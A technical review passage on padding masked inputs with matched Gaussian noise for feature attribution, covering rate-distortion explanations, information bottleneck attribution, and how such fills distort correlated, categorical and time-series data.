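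Classifiers are rarely linear, if only because the last step usually converts a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. In an invented example, suppose a network is linear up to that step and the noise gives the raw score a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Mean fill then gives a raw score of 3, which the usual logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts to a probability of 0.95. Noise fill gives an average probability of only about 0.87, because a high draw can add at most 0.05 while a low one can subtract much more. For a small amount of noise in a single feature, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gap is approximately ½σ²f″(μ), where f″ measures how sharply the classifier's response curves. Noise fill and mean fill can therefore give different attributions even when both inputs resemble the network's training data.

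The average over the noise is the more meaningful of the two if the aim is to find out what the classifier predicts when a feature's value is unknown. It takes into account the values that the feature might have had, and how likely they were. Covert and colleagues describe an earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, that averages over independent draws from each feature's actual distribution. Matched noise is a Gaussian approximation to this. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) writes Kernel SHAP's similar average, over K background examples, as

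v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ f(x_S, xᵏ),

where x_S stands for the visible features and xᵏ for the hidden features' values in the k-th example. With matched noise, the k-th noise draw takes the place of the k-th example.

The average over K draws has a typical sampling error of about s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the classifier's output across draws. In the five-reading example, s is 0.37. Four draws leave an error of about 0.19, which is larger than the average being estimated, and 64 draws leave about 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, so reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 1,400.

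Averaging over noise draws multiplies the number of runs, because every mask needs its own average. An occlusion map of a photograph divided into 196 patches takes 196 runs with a constant fill and 12,544 with 64 noise draws per patch. Using the same 64 draws for every patch usually makes comparisons between patches more reliable, because their averages then share much of the same random error, but it does not reduce the number of runs.

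Random fills are also useful for measuring the quality of an attribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines infidelity as the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. One version draws the baseline from a Gaussian centred on the mean input or on zero. This tests the attribution against many baselines, so the score depends less on one arbitrary choice.

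### The rate-distortion explanation

Macdonald and colleagues built an entire explanation method around padding with noise. They call a set of features relevant if keeping it fixed and randomising everything else leaves the classifier's score nearly unchanged, which is a version of sufficiency. For a set S of visible features, the distortion is

D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(x̃))²],

where E is the average over the noise in x̃. The rate is the number of features in S, and the rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set with a distortion of at most ε. Both terms come from the theory of lossy compression, where the question is how few numbers one can store and still reconstruct a signal to a given accuracy.

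In the five-reading example, keeping only the third reading guarantees a score of 1, so the distortion is zero. Keeping nothing gives a score of 0 with probability 0.836, so the distortion is half that, or 0.418. One feature is therefore enough for any ε below 0.418, and none is needed above that.

The distortion splits into two parts:

D(S) = ½ (f(x) − E[f(x̃)])² + ½ Var[f(x̃)].

The squared difference measures the change in the average score, which an occlusion map would also show. The variance increases the distortion for sets that leave the score unstable. Suppose the original score is 0.6 and the padded inputs score 0.2 half of the time and 1.0 the other half. The average is still 0.6, but the distortion is 0.08 because the visible features do not determine the prediction.

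Finding the smallest relevant set is extremely hard in the worst case. Keeping all d features always works, and Macdonald and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee to do much better than this unless P = NP, an equality that most computer scientists believe to be false. They therefore switch to a soft mask m and use gradient descent to minimise

D(m) + λ Σ mᵢ,

where a larger λ favours sparser masks. The result is a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

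Every step of the search requires the average over the noise. Sampling it can be too expensive for large images, so Macdonald and colleagues calculate it approximately with a technique called assumed density filtering. Instead of many noisy images, they pass a mean and a variance through the network, layer by layer. The rule for weighted sums is exact. Most units then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If its input z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of its output is

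E[max(0, z)] = σ g(μ/σ) + μ G(μ/σ),

where g is the standard Gaussian density and G the probability of a value below the given point. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 0.40, whereas applying the ReLU to the mean would give 0. The output of a ReLU is not Gaussian, but the method treats it as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance and goes on to the next layer. This removes the sampling error but introduces an approximation error, which more computing time does not reduce. It also requires access to the network's weights.

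The method has two versions. One keeps only a variance for each unit and ignores correlations, which corresponds to matched noise. The other keeps the 30 strongest patterns of correlation between pixels in the training set, so its noise is correlated across pixels.

In their main test, which resembles insertion, Macdonald and colleagues started from random noise, restored the original pixels in order of relevance and measured how quickly the distortion fell. They used 50 images from each of two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of STL-10, and averaged over 512 random starting points per digit and 64 per photograph. They compared their method with seven others, including LIME and SHAP. On the digits, distortion fell fastest with their method. On the photographs, this was true only for the first few pixels, and other methods reached lower distortions after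 more pixels were restored.

I would not read much into the ranking, because the method searches for masks with low distortion under this noise, and the test scores all the methods on distortion under random fill, which LIME and SHAP were not designed to minimise. The result shows that the search works despite its approximations. A fairer comparison would also use a fill that none of the methods had been tuned to.

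Kolek and colleagues later extended the method to other kinds of models and data, and went back to sampling. For photographs, they took 2,000 steps of gradient descent and averaged over 64 noise draws at each step, so each explanation used 128,000 noisy images. They took the mean and standard deviation of the noise from the photograph being explained, not from the training set. This keeps the fill close to the photograph's overall brightness and contrast, but also reveals a little information about the hidden pixels.

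The pixel masks looked jittery, so they also tried masking wavelet coefficients, which describe a picture as a sum of coarse and fine details. They matched the noise separately at each level of detail. The wavelet masks kept fewer coefficients than the pixel masks kept pixels, and still had lower distortion.

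## Which properties of the data does matched noise destroy?

The argument for matched noise holds exactly only when features are independent and Gaussian, and few real datasets meet either condition. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, a sensor's readings change gradually, and many features in medical or financial records take only a few possible values. Noise generated from only each feature's mean and variance can't reproduce these properties.

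### Correlated features

Take the unit with 100 inputs again, each with weight 0.1, mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, but suppose that every pair of inputs now has a correlation of 0.5. The inputs could be pixels in photographs that differ in overall brightness. In a bright photograph most pixels are above their means together, and in a dark one most are below. The variance of the output is now

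Var(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ²σᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j. The first sum is 0.04, as before. The second runs over 9,900 ordered pairs, and each adds 0.1² × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.0002, for a total of 1.98. The output's standard deviation is therefore √2.02, or about 1.42, compared with 0.20 for independent inputs.

Hiding half of the inputs removes 1.51 of the variance and leaves 0.51 from the visible half. Mean fill adds no variance, so the standard deviation drops to 0.71. Matched noise adds the individual variances of the 50 hidden inputs, which total 0.02, little more than 1 per cent of the variance removed. The standard deviation is then 0.73.

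If outputs are roughly Gaussian, a unit in the next layer that responds only when this output is above 7 will respond to about 8 per cent of real inputs, but only 0.3 per cent of inputs padded with either noise or the mean. Matched noise does keep the average output at 5, while zero fill lowers it by 2.5. But this advantage is smaller than it was for independent inputs, because the drop is now only 1.8 standard deviations instead of 12.5.

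For a unit that compares inputs instead of summing them, matched noise makes the output vary too much rather than too little. Such a unit might give 50 inputs a weight of 0.1 and another 50 a weight of −0.1. On real data, the shared brightness cancels out, and the output has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Filling the negatively weighted half with matched noise leaves nothing to cancel the brightness of the visible half, so the standard deviation rises to 0.73.

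### Smooth series and sharp edges

In a time series the most important comparisons are often between neighbouring readings. Suppose a sensor's readings have variance 1 and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the next. The variance of the step between them is

Var(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2.

Two independent noise values are uncorrelated, so the step between them has a variance of 2, ten times that of the real sensor. Each noise reading has an ordinary value, but the sequence jumps in a way that the real sensor's readings almost never do. *Structured Noise Modeling for Enhanced Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the effect of independent Gaussian noise on a series as jitter, and trains smooth, correlated noise to avoid it.

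The noise also has too little slow variation. If the correlation falls off geometrically with distance (0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on), the average of ten consecutive real readings has a variance of about 0.73. The average of ten noise values has a variance of 0.10, because independent deviations mostly cancel. A long stretch of matched noise therefore has nearly the same average level every time, whereas real sensor readings can stay high or low for a while.

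Most of the variation in a natural image is gradual, like the change in brightness across a sky, and its power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. Independent noise has equal power at all frequencies. It also gives each pixel unrelated amounts of red, green and blue, so a grey wall turns into coloured speckle.

This matters because the first layers of image networks usually contain many filters that respond to edges, and the simplest edge filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. With the numbers from the sensor example, a filter that detects steps above 1 would respond at 1.3 per cent of positions in real data and at 24 per cent in matched noise. Later layers would receive signs of edges almost everywhere in the hidden region.

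Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, give an example with a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. The network's score for "ptarmigan" fell from 0.44 to 0.19 when they replaced part of the bird with Gaussian samples, and to 0.16 when they instead replaced part of the background. Background can be real evidence for a species, but the score barely changed when they filled the same background area with more realistic content, so the noise is the likelier cause of the drop. This is a single picture, chosen as an illustration. The Gaussian came from an earlier method that was meant to take the surrounding pixels into account, so plain matched noise would probably do no better.

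People can immediately spot speckle in a photograph. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, point out that unrealistic fills may be harder to notice in time series, although they can make an explanation just as meaningless.

### Features that do not follow a bell curve

Suppose a medical record has a yes/no feature, coded 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, and 30 per cent of patients smoke. Its mean is 0.3 and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Matched noise has the same mean and variance, but it practically never produces a 0 or a 1. About 68 per cent of the draws lie between the two, 26 per cent are negative and 6 per cent are above 1. The training data contain only 0s and 1s, so no training example shaped the classifier's response to a value such as −0.2.

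A feature with two separate clusters of values has a similar problem. For example, a machine's temperature sensor might read about 0 when the machine is off and about 10 when it is on, equally often and with a standard deviation of 1 around each level. The overall mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 5.1. Roughly 30 per cent of matched draws fall between 3 and 7, but only about 0.1 per cent of real readings do.

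Many features also have hard limits. If a pixel can range from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 10 per cent of the Gaussian draws fall outside the range. Clipping them to the nearest limit makes them valid but shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.27, so it no longer matches the data. For a pixel that is usually dark, clipping shifts the mean as well. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 31 per cent of the draws are negative, and setting them to zero raises the mean to 0.14. An investigator could adjust the Gaussian so that the moments are right after clipping, but the fill would still contain far too many values exactly at the limit, unless the real data also have many there.

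Matched noise can also give a feature with more than two categories no value, or several at once. Programs often code such a feature as several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1. With three equally common categories, even if the investigator replaces Gaussian noise with 0s and 1s drawn independently for each column in the right proportions, only 44 per cent of the draws contain exactly one 1. Another 30 per cent describe a person in no category, and 26 per cent a person in two or three. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the columns of a categorical feature as a unit and fills them with one valid category, which also made its deletion curves smoother.

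### Words

Matched noise can't be computed directly for text, because words have no mean or variance. A language model numbers the words in its vocabulary, but their order has no meaning. Averaging word 2,000 and word 4,000 gives word 3,000, which may be unrelated to both.

The common alternative to matched noise is a constant, which can itself change the model's output. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) replaced a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with the padding token used to lengthen short sentences. The model's score for positive sentiment fell from 0.979 to 0.890, although the comma is almost irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film.

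An investigator can instead add noise after a language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that do have means and variances. But the real embeddings are a limited set of points, one for each entry in the vocabulary. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) notes that an embedding altered by a small perturbation does not correspond to any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) notes that parts of the straight line between two embeddings can also lie far from every real word. Matched noise changes an embedding much more than a small perturbation does. If the embeddings are spread out roughly like independent Gaussian draws, a matched draw is about as far from every word as two unrelated words are from each other.

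There is some evidence that the amount of noise matters. In *Noiser* (2025), Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embedding of one token at a time in six language models. They scored the resulting attributions on a logarithmic scale, by how much better these reflected the model's behaviour than random attributions did. Standard Gaussian noise scored 1.09 on average, and the same noise divided by its expected length scored 1.72. They did not try noise matched to the embeddings, and they added noise to each token's embedding instead of replacing it. Their best setting uses only as much noise as the prediction can withstand, so it measures the model's sensitivity to a token, not the effect of removing it.

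### Three partial repairs

The investigator can improve the random fill in three obvious ways without using the visible features to draw it.

One alternative is to draw each feature's value from its real values in the training set, independently of the other features. This restores the shape of each feature's distribution, so yes/no features are 0 or 1 again and no pixel leaves its range. It does not restore correlation or smoothness, because the draws are still independent. Hooker and Mentch tested such replacements and found that the resulting error depends on both the correlation and the amount of training data. When two features were weakly correlated, a few thousand training examples were enough to stop the forests and neural networks from overrating them. When the correlation was strong, more data reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

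Another option is to keep the Gaussian but match the covariances between features as well as their variances. The noise then rises and falls together across correlated pixels, and the noise in a time series becomes smooth. The values still follow a bell curve, so this does not help with categorical or bounded features. Covariances also describe only pairwise, linear relationships, so a Gaussian image with the right covariances looks like a cloud and contains no outlines or objects. A series with 17 sensors and 600 time steps has about 52 million covariances to estimate, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion, so in practice the investigator has to simplify them.

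Borgonovo and colleagues use a transformation that can also correct the distribution shapes of numerical features. They convert each feature's values to ranks and the ranks to Gaussian values, resample those, and convert the results back, so a feature never leaves the range of its observed values. They resample each feature conditional on all the others, but one could apply the same transformation to an unconditional draw.

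The third repair is to pick one training example at random and copy all the hidden features from it as a block. This preserves the real categories, smoothness and complicated patterns within the block. Unlike noise, however, the block may bring its own evidence, such as half a cat in a patch from a random photograph, so the investigator has to average over blocks from many examples.

All three leave a mismatch where the fill meets the visible features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data in which the visible part of a record contains "never married" and the filled part contains "husband", though each part is realistic alone. In the sensor series, the step from the last visible reading to the first copied one has a variance of 2, the same as with independent noise, because the two readings come from unrelated recordings.

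The table applies each fill to the earlier examples. The "sum" and "difference" columns show the standard deviation of each 100-input unit when half of its inputs are hidden. For the difference unit, the hidden inputs are those with negative weights. The last column is the sum of the expected squared steps inside a ten-reading gap in the sensor series and at the gap's two ends.

| Fill | Sum | Difference | Squared steps |
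|---|---|---|---|
| None (real data) | 1.42 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Matched noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 22 |
| Real values, drawn separately | 0.73 | 0.73 | 22 |
| Gaussian with all covariances | 1.01 | 1.01 | 5.8 |
| Block from another example | 1.01 | 1.01 | 5.8 |

Restoring the shape of each feature's distribution changes none of these numbers, since they depend only on means, variances and covariances. The block copy and the full Gaussian recover about a third of the lost variance in the sum. They can't recover the rest, because it came from correlations between hidden and visible inputs. For the difference unit they are worse than matched noise, because the hidden half now has a strong brightness of its own that is unrelated to the brightness of the visible half.

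Mean fill comes closest to the real total of squared steps, but partly by accident. The filled series is flat inside the gap, so all of its 2.0 comes from the jumps at the two ends of the gap.

A block copy helps most when the hidden features form large patches or long stretches. If the mask hides every second reading in a series, every step crosses a seam between original and copied values, and the block copy is as rough as matched noise. Even with a large patch, the classifier may still detect the outline, and only a fill generated from the visible features can remove the mismatch along it.

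### How much does this matter in tables of data?

Much of the evidence on these fills comes from tabular data. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared six baselines on five datasets, including credit-card fraud, spam and movement data from wearable sensors. They computed attributions with four methods, two of them versions of SHAP, and then ran deletion tests with random noise as the fill.

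No baseline was best everywhere, but four did well on average: a constant, a blur, a sample of training examples and a Gaussian. The other two, a uniform draw over each feature's full range and the example furthest from the input, often did no better than a random ranking.

Haug and colleagues centred their Gaussian on the input's own value, not on the training mean, so the fill stays close to the value it is supposed to hide. The Gaussian's good score is therefore weak evidence for matched noise that does hide that value.

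Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data. The good results for the constant and blur baselines don't fit this well. The researchers had rescaled the continuous features to a mean of zero, so a constant of zero would be mean fill, and a row of averages is not much like a real row. A simpler explanation is that the two bad baselines contain extreme values. In a spam dataset, for example, most words are absent from most emails, and a uniform draw would give an email very high counts of all of them. Two of the datasets had categorical features, which the blur, Gaussian and uniform baselines treated as continuous. Leaving these features out did not noticeably change the results, so invalid categories were probably not a major problem there.

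Hameed and colleagues criticise this study for using only one fill in all of its deletion tests. (They describe that fill as a Gaussian blur, although Haug and colleagues describe it as random noise.) They compared three fills in their own tests on small neural networks. Their threshold was the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels, which carry no useful information. If a real model falls below this threshold while it still has informative features, the likely cause is unusual inputs rather than lost information. The area by which the curves fell below the threshold averaged 0.007 when they filled with each feature's median (or its most common category), 0.008 when they drew each feature separately from its real values, and 0.024 when they used the most distant values. Preserving each feature's distribution therefore brought no improvement over filling with a constant.

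They also varied the baseline used to compute the explanations, and here whole rows of training data did better than the median. For explanations of single predictions, the gap between the resulting deletion curve and a random one was 0.195 with training rows and 0.081 with the median. Averaging the explanations over the whole dataset almost eliminated the difference. The worst baseline consisted of the five training rows most similar to the input. These are about as realistic as a fill can be, but they probably preserve most of the information that masking is meant to remove.

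*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between separate draws and block copies. The study computed eight versions of SHAP on risk data such as loan applications and fraud cases. The version that draws each hidden feature independently and the version that copies them together had the same average scores, 0.16 for deletion and 0.75 for insertion. People who reviewed cases with the explanations found the independent version somewhat clearer, though no version made their decisions more accurate. One of the study's two model types was logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step and so is not very sensitive to strange combinations of features. The result may not carry over to an image network, which depends heavily on how neighbouring pixels fit together.

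Strange combinations of feature values can badly affect a more flexible formula. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interaction terms, which multiply pairs of features, to Boston house prices. They then shuffled one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, so that each house received a real value from another house. The squared error rose by about 220, whereas guessing the average price for every house would give a total error of only about 84, the variance of the prices. When they chose replacement values that were consistent with each house's other features, the error rose by only 0.72.

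SHAP had the same problem with this model. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), it gave the property-tax rate a score of 448, and one of the predictions behind that score was a price of about −1,000.

A random forest trained on the same houses was hardly affected. Its predictions are averages of prices in the training data, so they stay within the range of real prices, however odd the combination of features. A classifier's probabilities also stay between 0 and 1, so an equally strange padded input would not produce an obviously absurd number.

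## What changes when the noise is added inside the network?

Matched noise in a photograph activates the edge filters in a network's first layers. One way to avoid this is to pass the complete photograph through the early layers and add the noise afterwards. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of this approach called information bottleneck attribution (IBA).

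IBA works on the activations of one hidden layer, which are the numbers that this layer passes on to the next. It estimates the mean μ and variance σ² of each activation R from a sample of images, and replaces R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is drawn from N(μ, σ²).

This is the formula for padding inputs, with activations in place of pixels and a soft mask λ. As with pixels, matching the noise is meant to keep the later layers' inputs at their usual size. Adding noise to the full signal would increase the variance, so Schulz and colleagues reduce the signal as they increase the noise.

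### How the mask becomes a map in bits

IBA searches for the mask that lets through the least information while the network still recognises the picture. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between R and Z, meaning how much Z reveals about R. An exact calculation would need the distribution of Z over all possible images, for which there is no formula. Schulz and colleagues substitute the noise distribution N(μ, σ²) and treat the activations as independent. The information in one activation is then the KL divergence between what the next layer receives for this picture and pure noise:

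D = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²z²] − ½, where z = (R − μ)/σ.

Dividing by ln 2 converts the score to bits. The score is zero at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.46 bits for an activation exactly at its mean and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations away. The score therefore depends on both the mask value λ and the activation's distance from its mean.

The search minimises

L = L_CE + βL_I,

where L_I is the total of these divergences and L_CE is the classification loss, −ln of the probability that the network gives the target class. A larger β closes the mask further. The mask starts almost fully open, at λ = 0.993, and the search takes ten steps of gradient descent, each with ten different noise draws. One explanation therefore takes about 100 runs of the network, while Kolek and colleagues used 128,000 noisy images. To draw the heat map, Schulz and colleagues add up the bits at each position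 in the layer's grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. In a picture of monkeys in a tree, the faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree almost none.

L_I can overestimate the information but never underestimate it, so the network can reach its answer without any region that scores zero. Schulz and colleagues concede that the network may still use such a region when there is no noise.

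The overestimate can be large. For independent Gaussian activations at λ = 0.5, the true mutual information is 0.50 bits per activation and the formula gives an average of 0.64. If two activations always have the same value, the true figure for the pair is 0.79 bits, but the formula counts the shared information twice and gives 1.28.

IBA searches for features that are sufficient for the prediction, so it may leave out others that the network could also have used. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues reversed the search in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021). They looked for the smallest set of activations whose removal destroys the prediction. On a chest X-ray with several severely affected regions, the reversed version marked all of them, while IBA marked two.

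### Half-open masks lose variance

Soft masks reduce the variance of activations just as they do with pixels. For a fixed λ and independent noise, the variance of Z is

Var(Z) = λ²σ² + (1 − λ)²σ² = (λ² + (1 − λ)²)σ².

It equals σ² only when the mask is fully open or fully closed.

| λ | Variance, as a share of σ² | Standard deviation, as a share of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
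| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

This loss also explains the extra 0.14 bits in the example with independent activations, because the formula compares Z with a Gaussian that has twice its variance.

Schulz and colleagues warn that Z does not generally have the same mean and variance as R, but they give a different reason. The search fits λ to each picture, so λ and R can be correlated, and the mean of Z then shifts by their covariance. Suppose an activation is equally often 0 or 2, and the mask keeps every 2 and replaces every 0 with noise of mean 1. The mean of Z is then 1.5 instead of 1, even though the mask never mixes an activation with noise.

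They explain this in an appendix and do not correct for it. Correcting the loss of variance would be easy. The formula

Z = μ + λ(R − μ) + √(1 − λ²)(ε − μ)

has variance σ² for every fixed λ. It would not remove the shift in the mean, which comes from choosing the mask to suit the picture.

Intermediate values of λ are hard to avoid in IBA. For every activation that the search ends up replacing with noise, λ has to pass through 0.5, so later layers receive inputs with too little variance during the search. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask to prevent a grid pattern, and the blur leaves intermediate values along the border of every region the mask keeps.

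### Results on ImageNet

Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on ResNet-50 and on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. In their main test, they replaced square tiles of the photograph with a constant, starting once with the most relevant tiles and once with the least relevant. They then measured the area between the two resulting curves, which is 0 for a random ranking.

With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, IBA scored 0.572 on ResNet-50 and 0.582 on VGG-16. The best competitor, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, scored 0.565 and 0.555. With larger tiles, Guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on ResNet-50. These margins are small, and Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on this test but used the published settings for its competitors.

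The differences were larger on a test of what share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object. On 11,849 photographs with fairly small objects, the share was 62 per cent for IBA on ResNet-50 and 47 per cent for the next best method. However, this test penalises a correct map if the network relied on the background.

Adding noise also raised ResNet-50's accuracy, from 76.0 per cent on the original pictures to 98.4 per cent with the optimised masks at the recommended β. For more than a fifth of the pictures, the map therefore explains an answer that the network gave only after the noise was added. Schulz and colleagues attribute the gain to the mask removing evidence against the correct class, but it seems to come from fitting the mask to the label. The search is given the correct label and can adjust about 400,000 mask values to reach it. In a second version,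 a separate network predicts the mask without the label, and accuracy at the same β fell to 66.0 per cent.

### Back to the pixels

IBA's maps are blurry because late layers have coarse grids. Earlier layers have finer ones, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that L_I overestimates the information more there, so the search removes too much. As they moved the noise towards the first layer, the broom in one photograph faded from the map. The overestimate may be partly due to double counting, since neighbouring activations in early layers are strongly correlated. Enlarging the grid assumes that each position in the hidden layer corresponds to a place in the input, which is not true of every kind of network.

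Their method, InputIBA, first runs IBA on a late layer. It then trains a small generative model to find a pixel mask with the same effect on that layer, and uses this mask to guide a final search with matched noise on the pixels. One explanation takes 24 seconds on VGG-16.

On a stricter version of the box test, InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and the learned masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi 0.421. InputIBA also did best in deletion and insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. When Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on altered pictures, InputIBA did slightly worse than the learned masks until they smoothed its maps. On film reviews classified by a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, IBA highlighted nearly every word, while InputIBA picked out the relevant ones. The final search again adds independent noise to correlated pixels, but the mask from the late layer limits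 how much the result depends on that noise.

### Text and transformers

Noise in a hidden layer also avoids the problem of computing matched noise for words. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to the language model BERT in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They argued that gradient-based methods miss some of the information behind a prediction. They removed the 11 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. The methods they compared included Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

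| Task | IBA | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

This is fairly good evidence for the rankings, because the test used the original network without noise. However, the results depend on the layer. Jiang and colleagues added the noise after layer 9 of 12, and in a separate check on 1,000 film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best maps.

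Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found that no single layer was consistently best for images either, and that maps from distant layers of the same network differed. They applied one shared mask to several layers, with matched noise at each. On a standard vision transformer, this improved the deletion score from 17.2 to 13.0 and the insertion score from 59.1 to 62.6.

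*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise. The researchers object that IBA's maps vary from run to run, depend heavily on β and can't show evidence against an answer. Their method scales all the activations in a layer from zero to their full values and adds up each activation's effect on the output along the way.

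The new method was tested on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, against an earlier adaptation of IBA from *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023). When only the high-scoring parts of ImageNet pictures were kept, the loss of confidence was 0.90 with the new method and 1.16 with the earlier one. Matched noise is evidently not essential for good results on such tests. But the new method also calculates the scores for picture parts differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. It also starts from a layer full of zeros, the kind of unfamiliar input that matched noise was meant to avoid.

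### Are the noisy activations realistic?

Adding the noise inside the network probably reduces the OOD problem but doesn't remove it. The noise no longer passes through the first edge filters. Schulz and colleagues also point out that activations tend to be roughly Gaussian after a convolutional layer, which pixels often are not. This second advantage is weaker in ResNet-50, where they add the noise after a block that ends in a ReLU. A standard Gaussian value passed through a ReLU becomes zero half the time and is never negative, while Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the ReLU's output is negative about a quarter of the time and practically never exactly zero.

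Activations are also correlated, partly because neighbouring positions in a hidden layer receive information from overlapping parts of the picture. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric argument to show why this matters. Suppose a network's real activations, plotted two at a time, fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Independent noise often produces such combinations, as it does with correlated pixels.

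Some shifts away from a network's natural activations are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but others can mislead. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a change to the activations switched the answer from class B to class A, but in one case only by activating a unit that stays inactive on every real input of either class. An investigator who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the change had revealed how the network normally recognises class A. In tests on real networks, three common ways of altering activations all moved them away from their natural distribution.

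Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimated how much this kind of mismatch can distort a measurement. They tested GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences where it has to name the person who receives something. They replaced the output of one component at a time, either with its real output for another sentence or with the constant that did the least damage. Neither replacement contains information about the current sentence. For the median component, the constant caused 17.7 per cent as much loss as the outputs from other sentences. Li and Janson attribute the rest of the loss from those outputs to the false or conflicting information they introduce. They also prove that no fill chosen independently of the input, including matched noise at λ = 0, can do less damage on average than the best constant.

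Real activations from another input are at least consistent with each other. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends them over noise because they are more likely to preserve features such as the few extremely large activations found in language models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that Gaussian noise can take a model far out of its usual distribution, but this warning is about noise added to word embeddings, not noise matched at a hidden layer as in IBA.

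None of these studies tested IBA. A direct test could run IBA on many pictures and count the units in later layers that activate with the noise but never on real pictures. Comparing the usual formula with the variance-preserving one would also show how much of the problem comes from half-open masks and how much from lost correlations.

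## Does noise padding bring time series closer to the training data?

Matched noise is supposed to make a padded series resemble the series the classifier learned from. Liu and colleagues tested this while developing TimeX++, their explanation method for time series. They filled the hidden readings with zeros, the training mean or matched noise, and measured how far each set of padded series was from the original data. They did the same for the output of the network that TimeX++ trains to correct padded series. Zheng and colleagues give the results for four datasets in their August 2026 extension.

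Queen and colleagues designed all four synthetic datasets so that the readings that determine the class are known and explanations can be checked against them. In FreqShapes, spikes point up or down and recur every 10 or 17 steps, which gives four classes (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, *TimeSAE*, 2026). In SeqComb-UV, a series can contain two short stretches that rise or fall, and the class depends on the combination. SeqComb-MV spreads the same patterns over several channels. In LowVar, the signal is an unusually calm stretch in a noisy series.

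### Three measures of closeness

Kernel density estimation (KDE) measures how common series like a given one are in the training data. It treats each series as a point with one coordinate per reading, places a small bell-shaped bump K on each of the n training series xᵢ, and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ).

A fill's score is the average of log p over the padded series. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

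Sridhar and colleagues used the KL divergence to compare class frequencies. Here it measures how much the distribution of whole time series differs before and after padding, and lower values are better.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity k(x, y), which is 1 for identical series and close to 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are two real series and y and y′ are two padded ones, then

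MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

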